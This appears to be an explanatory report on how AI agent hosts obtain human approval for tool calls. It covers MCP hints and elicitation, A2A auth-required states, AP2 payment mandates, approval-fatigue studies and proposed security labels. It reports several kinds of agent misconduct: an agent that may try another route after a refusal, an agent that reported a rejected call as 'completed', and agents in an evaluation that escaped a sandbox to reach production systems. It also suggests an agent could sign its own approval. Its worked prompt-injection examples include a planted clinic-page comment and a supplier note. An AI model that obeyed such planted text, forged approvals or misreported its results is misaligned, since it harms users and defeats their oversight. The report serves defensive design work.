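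The 40% is invented, so the result is only an illustration. Some of the 20 labels might also be accurate under MCP's narrower definition. But the example shows why a host shouldn't treat a 5.4% miss rate as a 5.4% risk from each label it trusts.

Because the study assumes honest servers, the 5.4% measures the cost of mistakes and differing definitions, but not the cost of lies.

### Could a host tell the server that a person approved?

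If every server refused when it couldn't ask the user, some would refuse calls the user had already approved in the host's prompt, because a server can't detect that approval. This would happen in 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

Yao and colleagues propose letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers could go ahead in these cases. By subtraction, this would cut refusals across all hosts from 79.4% to 65.0%. The remaining refusals would continue until more hosts added an approval prompt or support for elicitation.

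A general declaration would be too coarse for some hosts. Codex CLI prompts for some tools and not others, and a user can approve a tool for a whole session. If Codex declared that it obtains approval, a server might rely on that and delete a record when the user had seen no prompt, or had seen one an hour earlier for a different record. A declaration attached to each call would be more useful, though the server would still have to trust the host.

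IETF's *CHEQ* (2025), a draft proposal for confirming what AI agents do, sets a higher standard. It requires cryptographic assurance that a person approved the action, and it aims to give the server evidence that the user can't later deny. It also requires protection against an agent reusing an old confirmation, so approval to delete record 4471 should not authorise a second deletion.

Evidence that a person approved a call would be worth more than a declaration only if the agent couldn't produce it alone. If the key that signs an approval is on the same computer as the agent, and the agent can run commands there, it might be able to sign its own request. The person would need to approve with something the agent can't control, such as a separate phone.

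## Do people decide well when they are asked?

A signed approval can prove that a person clicked "allow", but not that they understood what they were allowing. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them the agent had done real harm, and the rest described working attacks or weaknesses. The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

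One such prompt asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`. This routine-looking command runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader couldn't have judged it from the prompt.

Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, and few people file one after refusing a bad command in time, so we can't tell from them how often approval fails. Weaknesses in the host contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, while the user's review contributed to fewer than either. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, some or all of them were permanently lost in 40% of cases.

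### What users say and what they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% reported reading them carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

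People also said they save their attention for requests that seem risky. Of those asked, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so people are probably less careful in practice.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite from an earlier source. The high rate is hard to interpret because, if nearly all the calls are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

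In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less reason to read the prompts because none of their own files were at stake. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may have occurred because the fastest clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, the gap between 13.6% and the 47.7% who say they read carefully is too large to confidently attribute to the setting alone.

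### The arithmetic of fatigue

People who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic and others call **approval fatigue**. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026), the median decision on a conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds. If one prompt in 500 is for a call the user should refuse, the user answers an average of 499 harmless prompts first, which takes about two and a quarter hours at that pace.

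The chance of catching a dangerous call is roughly

P(user reads the prompt) × P(user recognises the danger, having read it)

Suppose a user recognises 80% of the dangerous calls they read about. If ten of 5,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt catches eight on average. If their attention slips and they read only one prompt in five, they catch 1.6 on average, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 16%.

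This would barely show in the approval record. If the user approves every harmless call, their approval rate rises from 99.84% to 99.97%. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which by the same arithmetic would be 15 in every 500, so most refusals would have nothing to do with danger.

A company has to test its reviewers to find out whether they are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. Anthropic's vendor did something similar with its swapped prompts. A company could do this with its own staff, as long as approving a planted prompt doesn't run anything, but each planted prompt also gives reviewers more to review.

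*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that more oversight helps up to a point and then makes things worse. This result comes from a simulation that nobody has yet fitted to data from real reviewers.

### Do people always click through?

Wang and colleagues compare agent prompts to browser security warnings and write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. (A browser shows an SSL warning when it can't verify a website's secure connection.) The best-known field data don't support such a high figure. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings.

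Chrome's SSL warnings did much worse. Users continued past 70.2% of them, according to a passage that Bitdefender quotes from the paper. Akhawe and Felt took the high rate as a sign that a warning's design can greatly affect what people do. The two browsers may also have had different users, which could explain part of the gap. Continuing isn't always a mistake, since someone may know that the site is safe and its certificate has merely expired.

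These results suggest that people don't ignore every warning, but they don't show that approval prompts work. A browser shows a malware warning when there is a specific reason to suspect the page, whereas a host usually shows an approval prompt because the tool belongs to a broad category in which most calls are fine. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting how many warnings people see.

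### Do rules written in advance work better?

People who tire of deciding on each call could instead set a rule once and let software apply it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

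One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and leaving ten for the user to decide. The third group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
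|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with automated review didn't. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Agents completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups (94.1% with approval of every action and 96.9% with automated review).

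The rules did poorly mainly because people left most decisions until they were prompted. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule would have blocked every attempt to access private information without blocking any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

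It is unclear why these people approved more often than the other groups. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. The study wasn't designed to test this, and the prompts they saw depended on the rules they had written.

The results for automated review also suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not improve their decisions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so blocking them still depended on people, who were no better at refusing with ten prompts than with 18. This may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

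An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many were probably glad of the help. That explanation is less plausible for the 12 who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

### What should a prompt show?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information leads to better decisions. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to write the raw invoice rows to `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

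The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
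| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last kind of prompt said that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but each group had only 20 people, so Hossain and colleagues' estimate of the effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. They also didn't register their analysis in advance. Because half of the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had a good reason to stay alert that a user facing one dangerous call in 500 doesn't have.

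Better prompts also take longer to read. The last kind takes 17 seconds longer than the shortest, which adds up to more than two hours over 500 prompts. A host can't reasonably require that extra time for every call, but it could for the few with serious effects.

### Approving the action that runs

A good decision protects the user only if the action they approved is the one that runs. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls this **consent integrity** and sets four conditions for it:

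- A trusted component outside the agent describes the action, working from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the action sends data out or destroys something for good.
- The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it.
- No other action can run under the same approval.

If any of these is missing, an attacker may be able to show the user a harmless action and run a different one.

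For the last condition, Weng's prototype computes a hash of the exact action when the user approves it, and checks the hash again before the action runs. If the user approves `delete_file` for a draft in the Downloads folder and the agent then changes the path to the tax records, the hashes no longer match and the prototype blocks the call.

The first two conditions are harder to meet, because software can't always tell what a command will do. Weng's prototype let 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary command-line programs through without a warning. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, so it would have to ask the user about nearly all of them. A system built to make each approval more trustworthy could therefore bring back approval fatigue. Weng didn't test the prototype with people, and assumed the protected dialog would exist instead of building it.

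A hash of the call doesn't detect changes outside the call. Suppose a user approves `delete_old_drafts` when three files match, but forty match by the time the call runs. The tool and its arguments haven't changed, so the hash is the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this **stale consent** and proposes a dry run of risky actions, so that the user approves the effect. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores the complete call while it waits for approval, then resumes that exact call. This prevents the arguments from changing, but the files or records they refer to may still change.

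A fuller approval also lists what must still be true when the action runs. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of publishing a make-up quiz, where the approval names the student, the opening times and a hash of the questions, and is conditional on nobody having attempted the quiz yet. An approval to delete the customer record from earlier might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_record",
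  "arguments": { "id": 4471 },
  "effect": "Deletes Harbour Café and 38 invoices",
  "preconditions": { "invoice_count": 38 },
  "expires_at": "2026-10-14T17:45:00Z",
  "max_uses": 1
}
```

If someone adds a 39th invoice before the deletion, the precondition fails and the user has to decide again. The server must check this, because the host has no access to the invoices. The expiry time keeps a forgotten approval from taking effect next week. The limit of one use keeps the agent from repeating the action, and approvals that last a whole session have none of these three protections.

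An approval request can also become outdated before anyone answers it. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, blocks the call if the user doesn't respond within a set time.

### Asking less often, and about the right things

Showing users fewer prompts should help, but probably not enough by itself. Suppose a filter removes most of the harmless prompts and, by mistake, one in ten of the dangerous ones. If users then stay as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they would catch 17% of the dangerous calls they see, or about 15% of all dangerous calls. That is three times the 5% that tired users catch without the filter, but most of the dangerous calls would still get through.

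How a host removes prompts matters too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an MCP host reuse an approval only within limits on the tool and its arguments, so permission to delete files in one temporary folder wouldn't extend to the rest of the disk. They tested this with only 16 people. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, since people also click "allow" because they're tired or have a deadline. Under Yan's suggestion, which avoids this problem, the host could detect a pattern, such as repeated messages to one colleague, and propose a narrow rule that the user then has to confirm.

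With plan-level approval, the user reviews the whole approach before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they engage more with plans. But they may reject a plan because it's bad engineering, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they'd spot a dangerous step. A plan also can't include an action that a prompt injection causes after the user has approved it. The host would still need to stop the agent from deviating from the approved plan.

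Refusals have a similar problem. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A host could let users distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't do this at all".

**Previews** are most useful when they show effects the user couldn't have worked out from the call, such as the 38 invoices. They depend on someone computing those effects correctly. Hossain and colleagues' monitor for detecting broken instructions found 89.2% of 120 violations, and a clean preview of one it missed would falsely reassure the user.

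Being able to undo an agent's changes removes the need for many approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and reverse it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%), and users had to step in less.

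The user still has to review the changes, and may skim a list of 300 altered files as readily as they would a prompt. But the list shows what actually happened, and the original files are safe until the user accepts the changes. Undo can't retrieve leaked data, so YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files. It also can't reverse a change on another company's server unless that company offers a way to.

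Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how, and require an extra confirmation if they can't. This fits how people think about risk, since 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. MCP's hints don't record whether an action can be undone, so the host would need to get that information elsewhere.

Such prompts also have to stay rare. If every host adopted the cautious default described in the previous section, users would see prompts for most of the harmless tools that look dangerous, and they would soon click through even a special warning. A host that can restore a deleted file from the recycle bin should therefore delete it without asking and keep the strongest prompt for emptying the bin.

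## Who approves when one agent hands work to another?

A host can restore a deleted file from the recycle bin, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable flight by another company's agent. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book me a trip to Lisbon, 12 to 15 November, for under €900." The assistant passes the job to a travel company's agent, which finds a flight for €310, a hotel for €440 and an airport transfer for €60. To pay, the travel company's agent calls a payment server, which needs the user's consent. The user may never have heard of the payment server and has no connection to it.

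| Who needs approval | How it can reach the user | What the user sees | Whose word it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Directly, on the screen | The request it is about to send | The user's |
| Travel agent | Through the assistant | Whatever the assistant passes on | The assistant's |
| Payment server | Through the travel agent, then the assistant | Whatever both pass on | The travel agent's |

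Either company could also contact the user directly, for example by email or on a web page, if it knows who the user is.

### Pausing a task in Agent2Agent

The assistant and the travel agent could communicate over **Agent2Agent** (A2A), a protocol for delegating work between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, says Google released the protocol in April 2025 and it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Through A2A, the assistant can read a card describing the travel agent and follow the job's progress, but it can't see the travel agent's tools, model or plan.

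A2A calls each job a task and gives it one of nine states, two of which pause the work until somebody responds. In the **input-required** state, the agent needs more information, such as whether the user wants a window seat. In the **auth-required** state, it needs authorisation, which in the A2A specification includes human approval before a destructive action. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes the same state as meaning that "authentication is required to proceed", which sounds like a request to log in. A developer could reasonably put a consent question under either state, so the assistant has to handle both.

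When the travel agent needs consent for the flight, it might return this:

```json
{
  "id": "trip-7c2",
  "contextId": "ctx-19",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-4",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Paying €310 for a non-refundable flight requires approval." }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The explanation is free text, so its quality depends on the developer. MuleSoft, whose software connects business systems, gives an example in its documentation where the explanation is only "additional authorization is required". Further details are in a separate block of data meant for software, so a user who saw only the explanation couldn't tell whether they were approving a login or a €310 payment.

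The assistant doesn't have to ask the user. Under the specification, it may instead negotiate, refuse, approve the request itself, or contact "another human, agent, or service". AG2's *Advanced*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, explains that when a remote agent asks for input, AG2 passes the question to a function that the developer writes. The function in the example asks someone at the keyboard, but a developer could easily leave the user out by writing one that always answers "yes". AG2 also keeps the question out of the agent's final response, so the user might never learn that the remote agent asked.

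Requests can also pass through several agents. If the travel agent had handed the hotel booking to a hotel company's agent, the hotel's agent could pause its task, the travel agent could then pause its own, and the request would reach the assistant.

The agent that asked for approval must arrange to receive it, in the form of what A2A calls a credential, outside the chain unless the parties have agreed otherwise. As Ghumare explains, every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back through it. With direct delivery, though, the travel agent may resume work as soon as it receives the credential, without telling the assistant. If the assistant still shows "waiting for approval", an impatient user might book another flight and end up with two. The specification therefore recommends that the assistant subscribe to updates or check the task regularly.

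The current A2A draft also doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The draft is quoted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity software for agents. Under the draft, an agent can't treat the pause itself as permission or assume that an approval covers later messages about the same task. If the travel agent adds €45 of insurance after the user has approved the flight, it needs some other basis for the charge, such as terms set by whoever issued the credential.

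### Relaying an elicitation

The travel company could instead offer its agent as an MCP server with a `book_trip` tool. It would then be a server to the assistant and a client of the payment server. MCP's rules for elicitation cover one client and one server at a time, so the travel server would have to link two exchanges:

1. The assistant calls `book_trip` and declares that it supports elicitation.
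2. The travel server calls the payment server's `pay` tool and makes the same declaration.
3. The payment server returns a question and its `requestState`, the notes it needs to resume the call.
4. The travel server returns the question to the assistant and packs the payment server's notes inside its own.
5. The user answers, and the assistant repeats `book_trip`.
6. The travel server unpacks the notes and repeats `pay` with the user's answer.

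In step 2, the travel server should declare support only if the assistant did. Otherwise the payment server may send a question that nobody can answer. If the travel server's developer never built a relay, the payment server has to proceed or refuse without asking. Of the 25 popular applications in the study by Yao and colleagues, only seven show elicitations by default. A question reaches the user only if both hops pass it on. If each hop independently had the same 7-in-25 chance of doing so, about 8% of questions would reach the user, though real travel agents may do better or worse.

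Step 6 can also go wrong, because `book_trip` starts again from the beginning. If it repeats the fare search and finds the flight for €325, the new `pay` call won't match the one the user approved, and a payment server that compares the two will reject it. The travel server should therefore save the original offer. Körbächer advises developers to keep in the state only what they can't safely recompute from the call's arguments, and a quoted fare is an example. A server can also store the details itself and send only a reference. This keeps the state from growing at every hop, but any copy of the server that receives the retry must be able to look up the reference.

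For a payment, a link to the payment company's own page is safer than a relayed form because the user's answer doesn't pass through either agent. But the travel server could still substitute a link to a fake page.

### A coding agent and its editor

The part of the assistant that runs the model may also be separate from the window the user sees. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors, which show the user what the agent is doing. If the user ran the trip assistant from an editor, the assistant could send the editor a `session/request_permission` message before handing over the job.

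Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls* describes a permission request that contains a title, a list of options such as "allow once" and "reject always", and optionally a description and a structured **subject**, which identifies the tool call or command that needs permission. Editors SHOULD describe the operation from the subject and present the title as text that the agent wrote. This helps if the agent has given a risky command a harmless title. An editor that relays a subject it doesn't understand SHOULD pass it on intact, so that the details can still get through when the software in the middle is out of date.

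Under the protocol, the agent MUST NOT proceed if the user dismisses the prompt. It also MUST NOT treat an answer it doesn't recognise as approval. It SHOULD ask again if the command or its target changes.

However, the editor may answer automatically according to the user's settings, and the agent receives the same "allow" whether the user or the editor answered. The agent also stores any "always allow" decision and determines how far it extends. Under the protocol, agents are supposed to state the scope in the option's name and stay within it, but the editor never sees the requests that the agent decides not to send.

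*ACP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a permission request that went missing at this hop. A user reported that Cursor's agent never sent the request to the connected program, so the program had no dialog to show. The agent rejected the tool call internally but reported it as "completed". This is one bug report, and no unapproved action ran. When an agent is booking a trip, though, a false "completed" could be serious, because the user might leave for the airport without a ticket.

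### What the payment server doesn't know

If the payment server authenticates only the travel company, then when it receives a "yes", it can identify the company that relayed the answer but not the user who gave it. MCP requires a server to bind each question to the user it is meant for. The payment server could satisfy a weak version of that rule by checking that the same travel company returned the answer, but this check would pass even if the company had mixed up two customers.

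The user has a matching problem. MCP clients must show which server sent a request, but the assistant is connected only to the travel server, so it will name that one. The user sees the payment company's name only if the travel server includes it in the text.

The description of the purchase can also change as the question moves up. The payment server has an exact amount, a recipient and perhaps a refund rule. The travel agent might summarise these as "Confirm your Lisbon flight?", and the assistant's model might shorten that again. Even if each summary is fair, the user could approve the flight without learning that it is non-refundable. Relaying the original text avoids this, but lets an attacker at the far end of the chain put text in front of the user or into the assistant's model.

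When a "yes" reaches the payment server, one from the user can look identical to one from the assistant's model. Either of the two agents between the user and the server could have supplied the answer, and the server has no way to check.

Tool hints don't travel up the chain. The payment server may label `pay` as destructive, but only the travel agent receives that label. Over MCP, the assistant receives the travel company's hints for `book_trip`, and over A2A it receives none. A2A cards list an agent's skills, but Ghumare notes that a skill is only a name, tags and examples. A request has no field for naming a skill, so the travel agent has to work out which one is needed from the text. As AGNTCY points out, a company's policy software then has no named operation to check when the assistant delegates the job. The first named operation appears several steps later, when the travel agent calls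 `pay`.

AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the assistant would declare the operation and the resources it expects the work to involve. The declaration could only narrow what the assistant was already allowed to do, because otherwise a caller could grant itself new powers by declaring them. The travel agent could then refuse a request to rent a car if the assistant had declared only flights, hotels and transfers.

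### Approvals that carry a signature

Some of this information could be kept if the approval were sent as a signed record. AGNTCY sketches one that names the person who approved, each agent acting for them, the task, the permitted action, the resource and an expiry time. It also identifies a key that the agent must prove it holds, so that another agent can't use a stolen copy. AGNTCY doesn't issue such records yet. Its software can already hold a call to a named tool and send a notification to a registered device, but nobody has connected that approval to A2A's auth-required state. The A2A project has also started work on a signed format in its experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026).

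Payments have a more developed design. Google announced the **Agent Payments Protocol** (AP2) in September 2025, and Ghumare describes payment authorisation as a layer that runs beside A2A, not inside it. AP2 calls its signed records **mandates**. The first version had three:

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | The merchant, then the user | The exact items, price and recipient |
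| Intent | The user, in advance | What to buy, with limits such as a price and an expiry time |
| Payment | The user | Information for the card network and bank, including whether an agent took part and whether the user was present |

If the user is present, the hotel signs an offer for three nights at €440, which commits it to the price. The user reviews the offer and signs it with a key on their own device. If the travel agent changes the price to €540, the signatures no longer match the offer. The agent can't create a new approval because it doesn't have the user's key.

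If the user is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate. For example, the user could sign "a flight to Lisbon on 12 November, under €350, valid until Friday" and let the agent buy when the fare drops. A merchant that isn't sure the purchase fits the mandate can ask for the user to come back and confirm.

A signature does more for the first kind of purchase than for the second. Software can check the price and the date, but it can't reliably check that a hotel is "quiet and central". A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions for agents to pick the most expensive room, and a €449 room would still be within a €450 limit. The merchant and the bank would then have a valid record of consent to a purchase that the user didn't want. Someone also has to track the total spent under a mandate. If two merchants each accept the same €350 mandate without checking for earlier purchases, the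 agent can spend €700.

Signed permissions also bind only the systems that check them. AGNTCY argues for task-specific permissions by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means, but weaker evidence for signed approvals, because the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, without waiting for permission. Narrower credentials might have limited how far they got afterwards.

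### Seven prompts, three or one

A system designer still has to choose when to ask the user for approval. Suppose the assistant asks once before delegating, the travel agent asks before each of three bookings, and the payment server asks before each of three payments. The user then answers 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 prompts.

| Policy | Prompts for this trip | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at every hop | 7 | Mistakes in prompts that the user has stopped reading |
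| Ask before each irreversible payment | 3 | Harm done before payment, and problems with the trip as a whole |
| Ask once at the top, with limits | 1 | Bad choices that stay within the limits |

**Asking at every hop** gives the user the most chances to object, but many of the prompts repeat each other. The travel agent asks about the €440 hotel, and then the payment server does too. If a specialist agent handled each booking and also asked, the total would rise from seven prompts to ten. Seven is manageable for one holiday, but an office assistant that books 40 trips would produce 280 a week, and the tests described in the previous section suggest that people catch less as prompts accumulate.

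**Asking only before payment** avoids most of the repetition, and adding more agents to the chain doesn't add prompts. But by then the travel agent may have sent the user's passport number to five hotels to compare offers, which the user can't undo by refusing to pay. If payments are approved separately, the user may also approve the flight and then find that the only hotel left costs €700.

**Asking once at the top** suits people who won't be available later, but they have to think of the right limits in advance. A limit of "under €900", for example, still allows a 5 a.m. departure or a non-refundable room. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules mostly left the decision for later by choosing "ask". Every agent further down must also receive and respect the limits, and free text can't guarantee that.

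A combination seems better for this trip. The user could set a budget and say which personal details the agents may share, then approve the flight, hotel and transfer together before anyone pays. That takes two prompts and lets the user judge the trip as a whole. The travel agent would have to hold all three offers until the user answers, but some fares will expire before then. For those, a signed price limit may be the only practical choice.

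The final prompt should show the original request next to the purchase, since AGNTCY argues that neither is enough to judge by on its own. For example, "Hotel Miramar, Porto, three nights, €440" looks like a reasonable charge, but seeing it next to "Book me a trip to Lisbon" shows the user that the hotel is in the wrong city.

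## Which richer labels have been proposed, and what would they change?

A tool that looks harmless by itself can complete an attack when the model combines it with others. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the most dangerous combination the **lethal trifecta**: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls one piece of content it reads may be able to make it find private data and send it to them.

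Suppose an assistant has three tools from three honest servers, and the user types "Check the clinic's opening hours and text my sister the time of my appointment." The assistant fetches the clinic's web page, where an attacker has left a comment telling AI assistants to text the user's latest test results to the attacker's number. The assistant searches the mailbox for the appointment and the results, then texts the appointment time to the sister and the results to the attacker.

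| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes, in the page's address |
| `read_email` | Yes | Yes, since strangers can write to the user | No |
| `send_message` | No | No | Yes |

Every tool worked as intended, and accurate hints wouldn't have revealed the danger. The first two tools are read-only, and `send_message`, like `send_email`, counts as non-destructive under the schema. Even without `send_message`, the session would be unsafe because the other two tools provide all three parts of the trifecta.

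As explained in the Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations, users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on all the tools in a session, not on any one server. The developer of `read_email` can't know whether the user has also installed `fetch_page`. Developers have therefore proposed labels that would help a host recognise dangerous combinations.

### What the proposals would add

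Major changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The March post listed five SEPs that would add annotations or something similar, and developers have suggested three more hints in a discussion on the specification's GitHub page. The uses given below for the three single-hint SEPs are inferred from their names.

| Proposal | What it would add | What a host could do with it | Status in March 2026 |
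|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity labels | Keep private data away from open-world tools | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of labels for governance and interfaces | Apply company rules, explain tools to users | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Check a tool's output before the model reads it | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Keep passwords and keys out of logs | Proposal |
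| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Prompt less often | Proposal |
| Discussion 2382 | `sensitiveHint`, `egressHint`, `reversibleHint` | Spot data leaks, warn about changes the user can't undo | Discussion |

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, the most developed of these. Morrow, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five labels that a server could attach to a result:

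- **`sensitiveHint`:** how sensitive the data is (low, medium or high).
- **`privateHint`:** whether the data is private.
- **`openWorldHint`:** whether the data came from outside.
- **`maliciousActivityHint`:** whether the server noticed signs of an attack.
- **`attribution`:** where the data came from.

The labels persist throughout the session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false hint stays true once any result sets it, and the list of sources grows. The client can also attach labels to later requests to notify the next server that it is receiving private data.

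The vocabulary hasn't settled, though. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) submitted a trial Python kit for SEP-1913. Its labels also cover the type of data (such as health records or credentials), where the data comes from and goes to, and how severe the outcome could be. The kit includes a policy engine and a sample clinic server with eight labelled tools. Its tests check that the software handles the labels correctly, but they don't check whether agents leak less data.

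Jonathan Hefner, one of MCP's maintainers, raised a more basic objection to an early draft of SEP-1984, writing that it wasn't clear to him how a client would behave differently when it received the labels. `trustedHint` has a worse problem if servers set it themselves, since the operator of a malicious server has every reason to label its tools trusted.

Two of the three hints from the discussion match parts of the lethal trifecta. `sensitiveHint` would mark access to private data, and `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out. Dumbris (2026) writes in *Deep Dive* that all three map directly to the trifecta, but `reversibleHint` concerns whether the user can undo a change, and untrusted content would still depend on the existing open-world hint. `egressHint` would end that hint's double role by letting a host distinguish a tool that brings in strangers' text from one that sends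 out the user's data. In the discussion, `sensitiveHint` is a yes-or-no label on a tool, whereas in SEP-1913 it grades a result.

### What has happened since March 2026

The maintainers have adopted none of these proposals. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol kept the four existing hints, and as of late November the protocol's index of SEPs listed none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final.

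In April, the maintainers chartered a Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Reichel, to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lets the group make recommendations but not binding decisions. The group's agenda includes SEP-1913, SEP-1984, SEP-1862 (on labels for individual calls) and SEP-2417 (on model preferences), but not the three single-hint proposals.

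Those three may have lapsed. They had no sponsor in March, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant and closes after six months. Judging by their numbers, developers probably filed them in August or September 2025, so the six months would have ended by about the end of March.

The drafts also face a long wait. The Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap schedules the next release for 30 March 2027, with review closing in mid-January. Older proposals now need sponsorship from a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review, and sponsorship from an interest group doesn't count. Tool hints aren't among the roadmap's priorities, so proposals about them are likely to wait longer and be held to a higher standard.

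The roadmap mentions another kind of annotation, which states who a piece of content is for and how important it is. Most implementers haven't adopted these labels, and the maintainers are considering whether to deprecate them. SEP-1913 would also have servers label content, so implementers could decline to adopt it too.

### Labels on results

A label on a tool has to cover everything the tool might return. *Add open world hints for tools*, by omgitsads at GitHub, proposed marking nearly all of the GitHub server's read-only tools as open-world, because almost any result can include user-written text. That would be accurate, but a host would then treat a colleague's note in a private project the same way as a stranger's complaint.

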